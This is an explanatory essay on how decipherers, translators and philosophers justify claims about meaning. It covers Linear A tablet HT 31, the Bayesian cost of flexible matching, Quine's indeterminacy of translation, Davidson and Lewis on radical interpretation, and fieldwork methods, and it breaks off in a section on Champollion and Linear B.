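# How translators, decipherers and historians justify claims about meaning without controlled experiments

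## What is being inferred, and from what evidence?

Decipherment, translation and historical criticism are ways to work out what people meant by texts, signs and actions when no one is left to ask. A decipherer finds the sounds or words that the signs of an unread script stand for. A translator expresses the content of a text in another language, and a historian judges what a document or action shows about the people behind it. No one in these fields can rerun the past, yet some of their results are as secure as those in the laboratory sciences, while others are worthless. Telling them apart requires identifying exactly what a scholar is claiming and what evidence supports it.

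### One tablet, several questions

A scribe at Haghia Triada in southern Crete wrote the clay tablet HT 31 sometime between about 1600 and 1425 BC. The tablet is in Linear A, a script used by the Minoan civilisation, and nobody has identified the language it records. Seven drawings of vessels survive on it, from a three-legged cauldron to a tiny cup, and five of them have a short word above them. The word above one pear-shaped jar, conventionally read *su-pu*, goes with the number 10, and the word above the smallest cup, *pa-ta-qe*, goes with 3,000. Duhoux (2000–2001), in *Un inventaire linéaire A de vases*, calls the text nearly bilingual because each picture probably gives the meaning of the word above it.

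The sounds in *su-pu* come from Linear B, a later Cretan script that can be read, on the assumption that signs of the same shape kept the same value. One sign, known to specialists only as \*56, has a disputed value even in Linear B, and it occurs in three of the five words. Which language the scribe was writing and what the words meant are two further questions. *Su-pu* could name the jar or its contents. Even a reader who knew every word would still have to work out whether the scribe was counting stock, recording a delivery, or setting a price.

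Scholars can also make mistakes in seeing the signs. Arthur Evans, the excavator of Knossos, published a drawing of HT 31 with a clearly legible sign between the handles of the cauldron, and later scholars kept looking for it. A high-magnification photograph eventually showed that it was two tiny pebbles in the clay.

### Script, language and meaning

A script is a system of written signs, and a language can change scripts without becoming another language. Greek scribes used Linear B, then a syllabary on Cyprus (a script with one sign per syllable), then the alphabet. Ferrara and Tamburini (2022), in *Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts*, adopt a classification from 1975 that sorts problems by what scholars know at the outset:

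| | Language known | Language unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Script known** | Ordinary reading | Sumerian, Hittite, Eteocretan |
| **Script unknown** | Ugaritic, Old Persian | The Phaistos Disc |

Texts in an unknown language are much harder to interpret than texts in a known one, even when the script is readable. Scholars recovered Sumerian and Hittite because the same cuneiform script also recorded Akkadian in enormous quantity. Eteocretan survives in a handful of inscriptions and remains obscure, although its letters are readable. Readers can also pronounce Etruscan but understand little of it.

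The line between known and unknown scripts is not sharp. *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean and Cypriot Scripts* (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024) classifies Linear A as a known script in an unknown language, but only because most of its signs are related to signs in Linear B. Even in Linear B, nearly a sixth of the signs still lack a certain sound value, according to Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*.

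A word's meaning can also be inferred when its language is unknown, as with Linear A. Many of its accounts end with the word *ku-ro* and a number, and on several tablets that number is the sum of the entries above it, so *ku-ro* means "total" or something close to it. The American scholar Cyrus Gordon derived the word from Semitic *kull*, as the Biblical Archaeology Society notes in a caption to HT 31. The translation stands even if Gordon was wrong, because it rests on arithmetic. David Marjanović, commenting on Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026), says he would not really call Linear A undeciphered, because most of the documents are in effect spreadsheets that a modern reader can follow.

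### The kinds of evidence

Internal patterns are regularities that a scholar can find without knowing how any sign was pronounced. The simplest is the number of different signs. Robinson (2002), in *Silent letters from the past*, gives 20 to 40 signs for an alphabet, 40 to 90 for a syllabary, and hundreds for a script that mixes syllables with signs for whole words. The decipherers of Ugaritic counted 30 signs, so they could immediately rule out a system like Babylonian cuneiform. Layout is also evidence. Two entries on HT 31 consist of a word and a number with no drawing. Duhoux reasons that these words must name vessels, because measured goods would need a unit of measure, and that the parallel words above the drawings probably name vessels too. The argument is good, but it assumes that the scribe was consistent.

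An anchor is an item whose meaning is known from outside the text, such as a king's name or a picture beside a word. Place names are especially useful because they can outlast the language that coined them. The two versions in a bilingual, a document with the same content in two languages or scripts, seldom correspond word for word, so decipherers still need other evidence. Ferrara and Tamburini explain that decipherers usually use a bilingual first to locate names, which scribes copy by sound instead of translating. Matching the positions of the names in the two versions yields sound values, which the decipherer can then try elsewhere.

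Related languages supply vocabulary and grammar, as Coptic did for Egyptian hieroglyphs and the living Mayan languages did for Maya glyphs. *Cracking the code* (Adkins, 2026) argues that every successful decipherment has relied on either a bilingual text or a known related language, and that Linear A has neither.

Archaeological setting is the evidence that depends least on how anyone reads the signs. In one storeroom of the villa at Haghia Triada, excavators found some fifteen types of clay vessel, two bronze basins, and hundreds of handleless conical cups in stacks of 12 to 15. The tablet HT 31 originally listed about twelve types of vessel, one of them very probably bronze, and small conical cups make up more than 87% of the surviving total. At a site on the island of Kea, such cups were 1,164 of 1,318 catalogued vessels, or 88%. Duhoux concludes that the tablet is a storeroom inventory.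 He chose the Kea figure from among several, so the closeness of the two percentages is weak evidence, but that choice does not affect the general point that Minoan stores contained a great many cheap cups and few cauldrons.

Scholars use several kinds of evidence at once. Cuneiform specialists, for example, draw on sign shapes, language and context at every stage from reading the signs to translating them, according to the University of Hamburg's *Can Artificial Intelligence Decipher Cuneiform Tablets?* (2026). This makes them better readers, but it also risks circular reasoning, because a guess about the meaning can determine how someone reads a damaged sign, and that reading can then be used as evidence for the guess.

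### What stands in for an experiment

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter changes one factor, compares the result with a case in which that factor stayed the same, and repeats the procedure to see whether chance explains the difference. A linguist with a living speaker can do something similar by holding up a bigger jar, or the same jar empty, and asking whether it is still a *su-pu*. (The philosopher W. V. Quine held that rival translations would still fit the answers even after unlimited questioning of this kind.) Scholars cannot question a dead scribe, so they need substitutes for these steps, and each substitute is weaker in some respect than the step it replaces.

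Interpreters cannot intervene by changing what a scribe wrote. The nearest substitute is to test a hypothesis on held-out evidence, meaning texts that played no part in forming it. Michael Ventris, who deciphered Linear B in 1952, made such a check the last of his three stages, after analysing the texts and trying out sound values. The check, preferably on "virgin material", was meant to exclude what he called "fantasy, coincidence or circular reasoning". Texts found later are the best material because they cannot have influenced the hypothesis, but researchers cannot obtain them on demand.

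Duhoux's article contains an example of a rule tested on the data used to refine it, with no held-out evidence. He wanted to know whether pot names that begin with the same sign tend to be related words, and looked at a Linear B list of twelve pot names from Mycenae. Nine of them shared a first sign with another name, and six of those nine were certainly or possibly related to a name with the same first sign. Leaving out the most common initial sign improved the score to six of seven. Also requiring the second signs to share a consonant made it six of six. But each refinement came from the same list, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the rule would do on another list. Duhoux calls the word analysis he builds on this extremely hypothetical.

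In place of a comparison group, interpreters can use control texts. They apply the same method to scrambled, invented or foreign material and see whether it also yields a "reading". Another version of this test keeps the real texts but scrambles the sound values of the signs. David Packard did this for Linear A in the 1970s, making nine fictitious decipherments by randomly reassigning the Linear B values among signs of similar frequency. He then counted pairs of similar words that differed as variant forms of a single word would be expected to. The genuine Linear B values produced about twice as many pairs as the fictitious sets did on average. This supports using Linear B sound values for Linear A, but it also shows how much apparent confirmation can come from values that are certainly wrong.

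Independent interpreters provide a check similar to repetition. If two people work separately on the same text and reach the same reading, the result probably does not depend on one person's ingenuity. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both start from the same mistake. Evans's drawing, for example, showed two pebbles as a sign, and scholars working from it could all have agreed that the sign was there.

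### Free choices

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Some of it is unavoidable when the texts are few and fragmentary. Interpreters add to it through free choices, which are options they can adjust to make a reading fit.

Jan Best's 1989 reading of HT 31 shows how these add up. Best took the tablet to be written in a Semitic language and to record an exchange of pots for silver and gold. He matched all five words above the drawings to Semitic words, for instance *su-pu* to Akkadian *sappu*, "basin". To do so, he read the disputed sign \*56 as *pe*, where Gordon had at different times preferred two other values, and let the pot names switch between grammatical cases. He also added a final sign *na* to the word *sa-ja-ma* to get the word for silver. Duhoux checked the published photograph and found that the supposed *na* is the numeral 30. Duhoux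 also doubts that anyone paid gold for 3,000 small clay cups.

Some free choices are legitimate. Linear A spelling, for example, does not distinguish *l* from *r*, so a reader has to allow either. But a reading is weaker if it depends on many such choices, or if the interpreter settled them after seeing which ones worked. A recent study of the Phaistos Disc, a unique stamped text with 45 different signs, raises the same issue. *Лингвист восстановил возможное звучание всех знаков Фестского диска* (2026), on the Russian site Naked Science, reports that the linguist Brent Davis gave the signs experimental sound values and, where several were possible, chose those that made neighbouring signs form pairs found in Linear A. With these values, 108 of the disc's 115 different pairs occur in Linear A. Because the values were chosen partly to produce matches, a high score was likely from the start.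 The useful comparison is with the score that the same procedure would give a scrambled disc. Davis presents the work as an experiment, not a decipherment, according to Ancient Origins' *Was the Phaistos Disk Written in a Secret Script to Hide Sacred Texts?*

### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

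The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

In an invented example, a scholar puts the odds that a text is in language L at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A word beside a picture of a jar then turns out to resemble L's word for "jar". Suppose the scholar had fixed the spelling rules and the dictionary in advance, and that such a match would occur 90% of the time if the text is in L and 5% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, and the probability rises to 67%.

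Now suppose the scholar tried twenty variants, changing the vowels, the value of a doubtful sign or the word for a container, and each had an independent 5% chance of matching by accident. A wrong language would produce at least one match with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Even if the right language were certain to match, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. The odds become 1.6 to 9, so the probability rises from 10% to only about 15%, although the match looks the same on the page as it would if the scholar had tried only one variant.

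The ratios for several matches can be multiplied if the matches are independent. Five loose matches give a combined ratio of about 9, half that of the single strict match. For HT 31 even 9 would be too high, because three of the five Semitic pot names depend on the same decision about \*56.

The rule also shows why the choice of rival hypothesis matters. Duhoux argues that even if all five pot names were Semitic, Linear A would not therefore be a Semitic language, because people borrow words for pots. Greek took *kados*, "jar", from a Semitic language and remained Greek. Five good matches would be strong evidence for a Semitic language if the only alternative were coincidence, but they are worth very little if the alternative is a non-Semitic language that borrowed its pot names, since both hypotheses predict them. Grammar would be better evidence, because languages borrow verb endings far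 less readily than nouns. In Linear A, the best place to look for grammar is the religious dedications, which have the richest sentence structure in the corpus. Duhoux argues that Semitic readings had failed to explain these texts in more than forty years of trying. Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, used a formula in them as the key to a new Semitic reading, which he announced in June 2026. Linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim when AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) appeared.

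## Can evidence fix one correct translation?

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that rival translations would survive unlimited questioning of a living speaker and that no fact makes one of them the right one. This second, stronger claim is his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. A detective may never have enough evidence to name a thief who does exist, but Quine held that in translation there is often no right answer to find.

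### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine used the term radical translation for translating a language that has no known relatives and no interpreters. He imagined a rabbit running by, a speaker saying "Gavagai", and a linguist writing down "Rabbit" as a guess. Listening for more remarks would be a poor test of the guess, because speakers volunteer only one sentence at a time. If the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", the linguist never hears that someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

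Even the signs for yes and no start as guesses. In Quine's example, a speaker answers *evet* or *yok* (Turkish for yes and no), and the linguist does not know which is which. One test is to repeat the speaker's own remarks back. If the speaker usually answers *evet*, it probably means yes. If all the later work goes badly, the linguist can reverse this guess.

Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as the class of stimulations that would prompt assent to it paired with the class that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is a short pattern of light on the eye, or of input to the other senses. Quine used stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. The linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" because the two sentences have roughly the same stimulus meaning. The match is rough because a speaker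 may assent after seeing only moving grass and a local fly, unknown to the linguist, that stays near rabbits. The method fails completely for "Bachelor", because two English speakers with different friends will assent to it at the sight of different faces.

Stimulus meaning therefore covers only reports of what is in plain view. The linguist can also identify the expression for "not", because it turns sentences a speaker accepts into sentences the speaker rejects and vice versa, and can find "and" and "or" in a similar way. For everything else, the linguist cuts utterances into recurring pieces and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they form a manual of translation, which supplies an English sentence for every possible sentence of the language, but the linguist has no independent way to check most of these translations.

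### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Quine gave two arguments for indeterminacy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out in detail. The "argument from below" is about what single words refer to, and concludes that reference is inscrutable. It runs as follows:

1. The only evidence for what speakers mean is their tendency to assent to or dissent from sentences in observable circumstances.
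2. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on its owner, and so is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life. The sentence "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning whichever of these the word *gavagai* applies to.
3. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. Only questions about sameness and number could separate them.
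4. To ask such questions, the linguist must already have translated "same", "two" and the plural. Those translations are analytical hypotheses too, and the linguist can adjust them.
5. Manuals that disagree about *gavagai* can therefore fit every answer that speakers would ever give.
6. If there were a fact about what *gavagai* refers to, the physical facts would fix it, and the relevant physical facts are the speakers' tendencies to respond.
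7. So there is no such fact.

To illustrate the adjustment in step 4, suppose the language has an expression *mek*, which seems to mean "is the same as", and a word *tul*, which seems to mean "two".

| Expression | Manual A | Manual B |
|---|---|---|
| *gavagai* | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| *x mek y* | x is the same as y | x belongs to the same animal as y |
| *tul x* | there are two x's | there are x's from two animals |

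The linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks, "Is this gavagai *mek* that gavagai?" The speaker assents. Manual A translates the question as whether this rabbit is the same as that rabbit, so "yes" is correct. If manual B also translated *mek* as "is the same as", "yes" would be a mistake, since an ear is not a foot, and the linguist would have a reason to discard the manual. But manual B translates *mek* as "belongs to the same animal as", so "yes" is correct again. When two rabbits sit on the path, the speaker assents to "*Tul gavagai*". This is true both in manual A, where it means that there are two rabbits, and in manual B, where it means that there are rabbit parts from two animals.

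Gareth Evans proposed a harder test in *Identity and Predication* (1975). A brown rabbit with one white foot can illustrate it. Speakers who see the rabbit reject "White gavagai", but under manual B they should accept it, because a white rabbit part is in plain view. The linguist can avoid this problem by translating the colour word as "belonging to a white animal". But the same speakers accept "White foot", which the new entry makes false, because the animal is brown. The manual now needs one entry for the colour word beside *gavagai* and another beside the word for foot, and it will need the same for "wet", "dirty" and many other words. Evans argued that an account of a language should explain how speakers understand combinations they have never heard before. A manual can do that with a single entry for "white", but not with a growing list of exceptions.

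This is a strong objection to manual B. It does not prove the manual inconsistent, and Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway have defended Quine by arguing that a further adjustment, however odd, is always available. But a defender who relies on this argument can no longer claim that the two manuals are equally good explanations.

A more general way of shifting reference escapes Evans's test. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite argument for inscrutability. A proxy function *f* assigns every object another object as its proxy, and never gives two objects the same proxy. Suppose that a name *a* ordinarily refers to the object *o*. The new scheme makes *a* refer to *f(o)*, and makes each predicate *P* true of the proxies of the things it was true of before. Then:

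"*a* is *P*" is true in the new scheme ⇔ *f(o)* is the proxy of a *P*-thing ⇔ *o* is a *P*-thing ⇔ "*a* is *P*" is true in the old scheme.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, Quine's student, described a scheme in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" remains true. Richard's *Inscrutability* (1997) describes a similar shift for German, with *Katz* for undetached cat parts and *Hund* for undetached dog parts, in which every German sentence keeps its truth value. A proxy function, the rule behind such a shift, applies to every predicate, so "white" needs no special entry for use with particular nouns. There is no reason to prefer the shifted scheme, since it is the ordinary scheme with an extra step.

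### Translating a whole theory

None of these shifts changes which sentences are true. Quine's "argument from above" is meant to show that whole sentences can have conflicting translations, one true and the other false. It starts from the underdetermination of scientific theories. A scientist whose experiment gives an unexpected result can keep almost any favoured statement by revising others, for instance about the instruments. Quine inferred that different theories could fit every possible observation. From there the argument goes:

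1. Two theories of nature, A and B, fit all possible observations but differ in what they imply about things no one can observe.
2. A translator can match a speaker's observation reports to English ones by stimulus meaning. Since A and B agree on all such reports, the match leaves open which theory the speaker holds.
3. The translator believes A, and so takes A to be the truth about the world. The translator can still attribute either A or B to the speaker.
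4. If the whole truth about nature leaves that choice open, no further fact can settle it.
5. So there is no fact about which translation of the speaker's theoretical sentences is correct.

Robert Kirk objected to step 2. He argued that matching observation reports leaves everything else open only if nothing else bears on translation, and anyone who grants that has already accepted indeterminacy without the appeal to physics. The objection seems right. The argument adds a vivid case, but it still depends on Quine's view of which facts matter. Dolan (1967) likewise argued that indeterminacy does not follow from the analysis Quine gave to support it. Quine also had no real example because, he explained, constructing a second manual for a known language would mean repeating the whole work of translation. The thesis therefore rests on reasoning about what evidence could establish.

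Noam Chomsky replied in 1968 that Quine had merely redescribed ordinary underdetermination. Every scientific theory goes beyond its data, and no one concludes that there are no facts about electrons, so linguists should not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. Quine answered that Chomsky had missed a further underdetermination in translation. Choosing a physical theory settles the facts about electrons within that theory, but a translator who has accepted a complete theory of nature, down to the last particle, still has to choose between translation manuals.

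Whether that answer works depends on what belongs in the complete theory of nature. Linguists prefer some translation manuals to others because they expect a short, common word to stand for a conspicuous whole object rather than its undetached parts. Quine called this a practical rule and warned against treating it as a law of speech behaviour. But it could be a law, or at least a tendency in how children learn words, and researchers can test that. If it is either, linguists who prefer "rabbit" are using the same sort of reasoning as physicists who prefer one theory to another. Quine needs a reason to admit unobservable particles into the complete theory while excluding unobservable facts about what speakers have learned.

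Quine reasoned that people learn language from the observable behaviour of others, so meaning can include nothing that this behaviour doesn't reveal. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Children may get all their data from behaviour and still learn something the data did not determine, because they bring tendencies of their own. Quine himself credited children with an inborn sense of which stimulations resemble each other, since without it, praising them for saying "red" at red things would never teach them the word.

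Linguists no longer accept Quine's limits on evidence. Krifka's *Varieties of semantic evidence* includes paraphrase, translation, communicative behaviour, the behavioural and physiological effects of processing meanings, and statistics from large collections of text. Quine anticipated part of this when he granted that a bilingual might have a private scheme of translation stored in the nerves. He replied that a second bilingual could have a conflicting scheme and still speak both languages in exactly the same way. His reply shows that speech alone would not distinguish the two, but a critic can answer that they differ in what they mean and that a neuroscientist might find the difference.

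Another objection, from Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock, is that if Quine is right about the language of *gavagai*, he is also right about English. There would then be no fact about whether English speakers themselves mean rabbits or rabbit parts by "rabbit". Quine accepted that an ingenious listener could reinterpret a compatriot in the same way. But most people are more confident that they mean rabbits than they are of any premise in his argument, which is a good reason to doubt the premises.

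### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson reworked the thought experiment under the name radical interpretation. His interpreter is not pairing sentences with sentences. The aim is a theory that gives the condition under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. For German, such a theory might include two entries for parts of sentences:

- "Der Schnee" refers to snow.
- "ist weiss" applies to white things.

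From these it follows that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. It is not enough for such results to be true. "'Der Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also true, since snow is white and grass is green, but it is useless as an interpretation. The interpreter can exclude it because *Schnee* occurs in other sentences, which speakers accept when they see snow and reject when they see a lawn. A few entries have to work across the whole language. (Readers of difficult texts face a similar dependence between part and whole, the hermeneutic circle.)

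Davidson's interpreter has slightly more evidence than Quine's, namely which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. For example, an interpreter might note that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But whether people hold a sentence true depends on both what it means and what they believe, so each observation depends on two unknowns. Davidson argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter must work out both at once, because detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs cannot be part of the evidence.

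An interpreter starts by assuming that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, a rule called the principle of charity. Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959, and Quine used it chiefly to protect logic. If a translation makes people flatly contradict themselves, the translation is more likely to be at fault than the people. The Spanish *No hay nada* is word for word "there is not nothing", but a sensible translator treats *no* and *nada* as two halves of one negative. Davidson gave charity a larger role, as a condition of interpreting anyone at all, and his aim was to make speakers intelligible more than to make them right.

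Davidson accepted that some choices would remain. If someone calls emeralds "blue", the interpreter can take the word to mean green and the belief to be true, or take the word to mean blue and the belief to be false. Davidson thought nothing in the world decides between these readings, and compared the choice to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The comparison suits the displaced Rome well, because a simple rule converts one scheme into the other, but further ordinary evidence would often settle the case of the emeralds. If the speaker also calls grass and limes "blue", the word probably means green. If the speaker calls grass "green" and only emeralds "blue", a mistake about emeralds is more likely.

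McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, criticised charity by arguing that if interpretation required it, sceptical worries about the external world could not arise, which he found absurd. Charity also carries a practical risk, because an interpreter who assumes that speakers are right will never discover that they are wrong. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, proposed that charity belongs to the stage of writing a first rough manual. On that view, a later draft can attribute foolish beliefs to people if the evidence supports it.

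Richard Grandy had already suggested a better rule in 1973, the principle of humanity. The interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that are connected to each other and to the world as the interpreter's own are. Grandy's example is Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter following the principle of charity would take Paul to mean the man in the garden, because that makes him right. One following the principle of humanity would take him to mean the man in front of him, because Paul could not know about the man in the garden and anyone might mistake the water for a martini. Grandy's rule adds what the speaker could have known as a new kind of evidence.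 It also assumes only that other people reason much as the interpreter does, which is weaker than assuming that they agree with the interpreter.

The American philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, extended the evidence as far as it can go. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and the state of every particle in his body, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis was not describing a method of research. He wanted to know how far the physical facts settle the rest, given six constraints that he took from common sense:

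- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by the interpreter's lights, with allowance for errors that anyone with his history would have made.
- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness.** He tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects others to do the same.
- **Generativity.** A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the truth conditions of his sentences.
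- **Manifestation.** His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle.** A belief is the same belief whether one states it in Karl's language or in the interpreter's.

Lewis thought that Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out beliefs and desires from all of Karl's behaviour first, and only then the meanings of his words. Someone who sets snares at a warren, for instance, reveals beliefs about rabbits before saying anything. The price is a strong assumption that people act for good reasons. (David Chalmers has since posed Lewis's problem for AI systems.)

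Lewis conceded that his constraints would not fix the meanings of individual words, and that several compromises among them might fit an imperfect person equally well. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If anyone proved otherwise, he wrote, it would show that a constraint was still missing. He called this a credo, and the word is accurate because he had decided in advance how to treat any counterexample.

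In the 1980s Lewis added a constraint that does apply to words. He argued that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use. All past uses of "green" also fit the meaning "grue", which covers green things up to some future date and blue things after it, but green is the more natural property, so "green" means green. For the same reason, "rabbit" means rabbit. The constraint rules out undetached rabbit parts and displaced Romes, but only for someone who accepts, as a basic fact about the world, that some properties are more natural than others.

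In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis corrected his account to say that an interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's kind in general, not for Karl alone. He gave the example of a faulty pocket calculator, whose internal state still counts as storing a certain number because the same state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. An editor reasons similarly when he calls a misused word in one manuscript a slip because other scribes used the word differently.

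### What fieldworkers can rule out

Some linguists have worked in nearly the conditions Quine described. Kenneth Pike, whom Quine cites, gave public demonstrations in which he worked with a speaker who shared no language with him. He would hold up a leaf, then two leaves, then a stick, then drop one of them, writing down what the speaker said each time. Within about an hour he had words, numerals and the beginnings of a grammar.

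Most fieldwork is done in a language that the linguist and the speaker share. *A guide to stimulus-based elicitation for semantic categories* (Majid, 2012) describes the traditional methods as asking "How do you say X?", requesting translations, and collecting stories. Linguists can instead show many speakers the same pictures, objects or film clips and record what they call each one. This is the nearest thing in practice to measuring a stimulus meaning.

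Translations are easy to collect but can mislead. Lisa Matthewson, who works on Salish languages in British Columbia, argued in *On the methodology of semantic fieldwork* (2004) that linguists should treat them as clues rather than results. In St'át'imcets, for example, which is one of these languages, a speaker can use the same article when first mentioning a woman in a story and when mentioning her again. English switches from "a woman" to "the woman", so a linguist who had only translations might wrongly conclude that St'át'imcets marks the same distinction.

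Matthewson's alternative was to collect judgements. *Linguistically establishing discourse context* (AnderBois and Henderson 2013) describes a task in which the linguist presents a sentence already known to be grammatical, along with a context, meaning the supposed facts of the world and of the conversation. The speaker then judges whether the sentence is true, or whether it is appropriate. *Language reports* (Erlewine and Kotek 2014) lists judgements of truth, appropriateness and grammar separately, because a sentence can fail in different ways. "Anna is coming too" is false if Anna is staying at home. If she is the only person coming, the sentence is odd, which is evidence about the meaning of "too".

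The sentences that speakers reject are especially informative. A large collection of stories may contain a hundred things that people call *gavagai* without showing what they would refuse to call that. The table below gives some rival meanings and contexts that would test them, assuming that ordinary speakers use the word as English speakers use "rabbit".

| Rival meaning of *gavagai* | Test | Outcome |
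|---|---|---|
| animal | A goat stands alone in view | Speakers reject the word, so the rival fails |
| white thing | A brown rabbit | Speakers accept it, so the rival fails |
| something running | A sleeping rabbit | Speakers accept it, so the rival fails |
| rabbit part, attached or not | A severed foot on the ground | Speakers reject it, so the rival fails |
| undetached rabbit part | None, if the linguist adjusts other entries | Survives |
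| rabbit stage | None, if the linguist adjusts other entries | Survives |
| proxy of a rabbit | None | Survives |

The alternative translations that remain make little difference to anyone who wants to understand what people are saying. With the adjustments in place, every whole sentence has the same truth value in every context as it does with "rabbit". For example, a historian who learned that *su-pu* might refer to undetached jar parts would not have to change any storeroom's inventory.

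Beliefs that everyone in a community shares create a more troublesome uncertainty. Quine imagined a sentence that all speakers accept whatever happens, and that a linguist translates as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". Charity counts against such a translation, but people hold surprising beliefs. If they hold this one, being a former man might be part of what *gavagai* means, or just something everyone believes about rabbits. Quine argued that no test of behaviour can separate the two, because no speaker ever dissents. A fieldworker can describe a rabbit that was never a man and ask whether it would still be a *gavagai*. This sometimes works, but the fieldworker must be able to describe imaginary cases in the language, and speakers must be willing to consider them.

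Speakers' judgements can be wrong. In one of Quine's examples, a speaker dissents from "Gavagai?" even though he can see the rabbit's ears, because he thinks the linguist wants to know whether there is anything to shoot. A speaker who offers a translation and is then asked to judge the linguist's version may conclude that the first answer was wrong and lose confidence. Fieldworkers therefore ask again in other contexts and with other speakers. How far they should move towards large quantitative experiments is still debated, and *Semantic fieldwork* (Matthewson 2022) addresses the question.

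Decipherers and historians have none of these remedies. Their corpus contains only what people chose to write, and no Minoan scribe left a list of the jars he would not have called *su-pu*.

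## How is an unreadable script made readable?

Most of the famous decipherments began with proper names, which sound roughly the same in any language. A bilingual text shows where to look for them. Without one, the decipherer first has to figure out how the script works.

### Ptolemy and Cleopatra

The Rosetta Stone, which French soldiers found in Egypt in 1799, carries a decree of 196 BC in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, hieroglyphic and the cursive Demotic. The Greek text names King Ptolemy. In the hieroglyphic text, one group of signs recurs inside an oval ring, or cartouche, and scholars already suspected that cartouches enclosed royal names. The English physicist Thomas Young matched this group to Ptolemy and gave several of the signs roughly the right sounds. But one name is a poor test of those sounds, because anyone can divide the sounds of "Ptolemy" among seven signs, and no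 one could detect a mistake from that name alone.

In January 1822 the French scholar Jean-François Champollion obtained a copy of the inscriptions on an obelisk from Philae. The Greek text on its base mentioned both Ptolemy and Cleopatra, and one of the cartouches on the shaft matched the cartouche for Ptolemy on the Rosetta Stone. If another cartouche spelled Cleopatra, the signs for the sounds shared by the two names should recur in it in predictable places. Champollion took the two spellings to be *Ptolmys* and *Kleopatra*.

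| Sound | Place in *Ptolmys* | Place in *Kleopatra* | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 5 | A square in both |
| t | 2 | 7 | A half-loaf, then a hand |
| o | 3 | 4 | A lasso in both |
| l | 4 | 2 | A lion in both |
| a | none | 6 and 9 | A vulture both times |

Only the signs for *t*, a loaf and a hand, did not match. Champollion argued that Egyptian had two signs for this sound, as English has *f* and *ph*. The comparison itself gave no evidence for this assumption, and it would have been worthless if he had needed the same excuse for every letter. But other cartouches supported him, because scribes used the loaf and the hand interchangeably when they spelled the same name.

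The two names gave Champollion values for twelve signs. He used these to read another cartouche as *al?se?tr?*, which he completed as *Alksentrs*, Alexander, and this gave him three more. But all three names belonged to Greek rulers, and many scholars, including Champollion for a time, thought that the Egyptians spelled out sounds only for foreign names and otherwise wrote in ideograms.

Names from before the Greek conquest could settle this. In September 1822 Champollion studied drawings of a cartouche from the temple of Abu Simbel. It contained a sun disc, an unknown sign, and the sign for *s* twice. He knew Coptic, the latest form of Egyptian, which Egyptian Christians wrote in a mostly Greek alphabet and still use in church. The Coptic word for "sun" is *re*, so he could read the cartouche as *re-?-s-s*, which suggested the pharaoh Rameses. A second cartouche had an ibis, the bird of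 the god Thoth, followed by the same unknown sign and an *s*. That suggested Thothmes, another early king whose name Greek writers had preserved. On the Rosetta Stone the unknown sign and *s* appeared where the Greek text mentions a birthday, and the Coptic for "give birth" is *mise*.

Champollion read the unknown sign as a plain *m*. Later scholars established that it stands for *m* and *s* together, and that the following *s* only repeats the second sound, but he had identified both kings correctly. He got the sounds from the names, and Coptic then let him recognise ordinary words made of those sounds.

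### What the tablets showed before anyone could read them

Nobody has found a bilingual text for Linear B. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958) describes how Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered the script without one. John Chadwick was Ventris's friend and collaborator, so he was hardly a neutral witness. But Ventris sent other scholars twenty working papers, totalling 176 pages, as he worked, so the record of his steps includes his mistakes and does not depend on anyone's memory.

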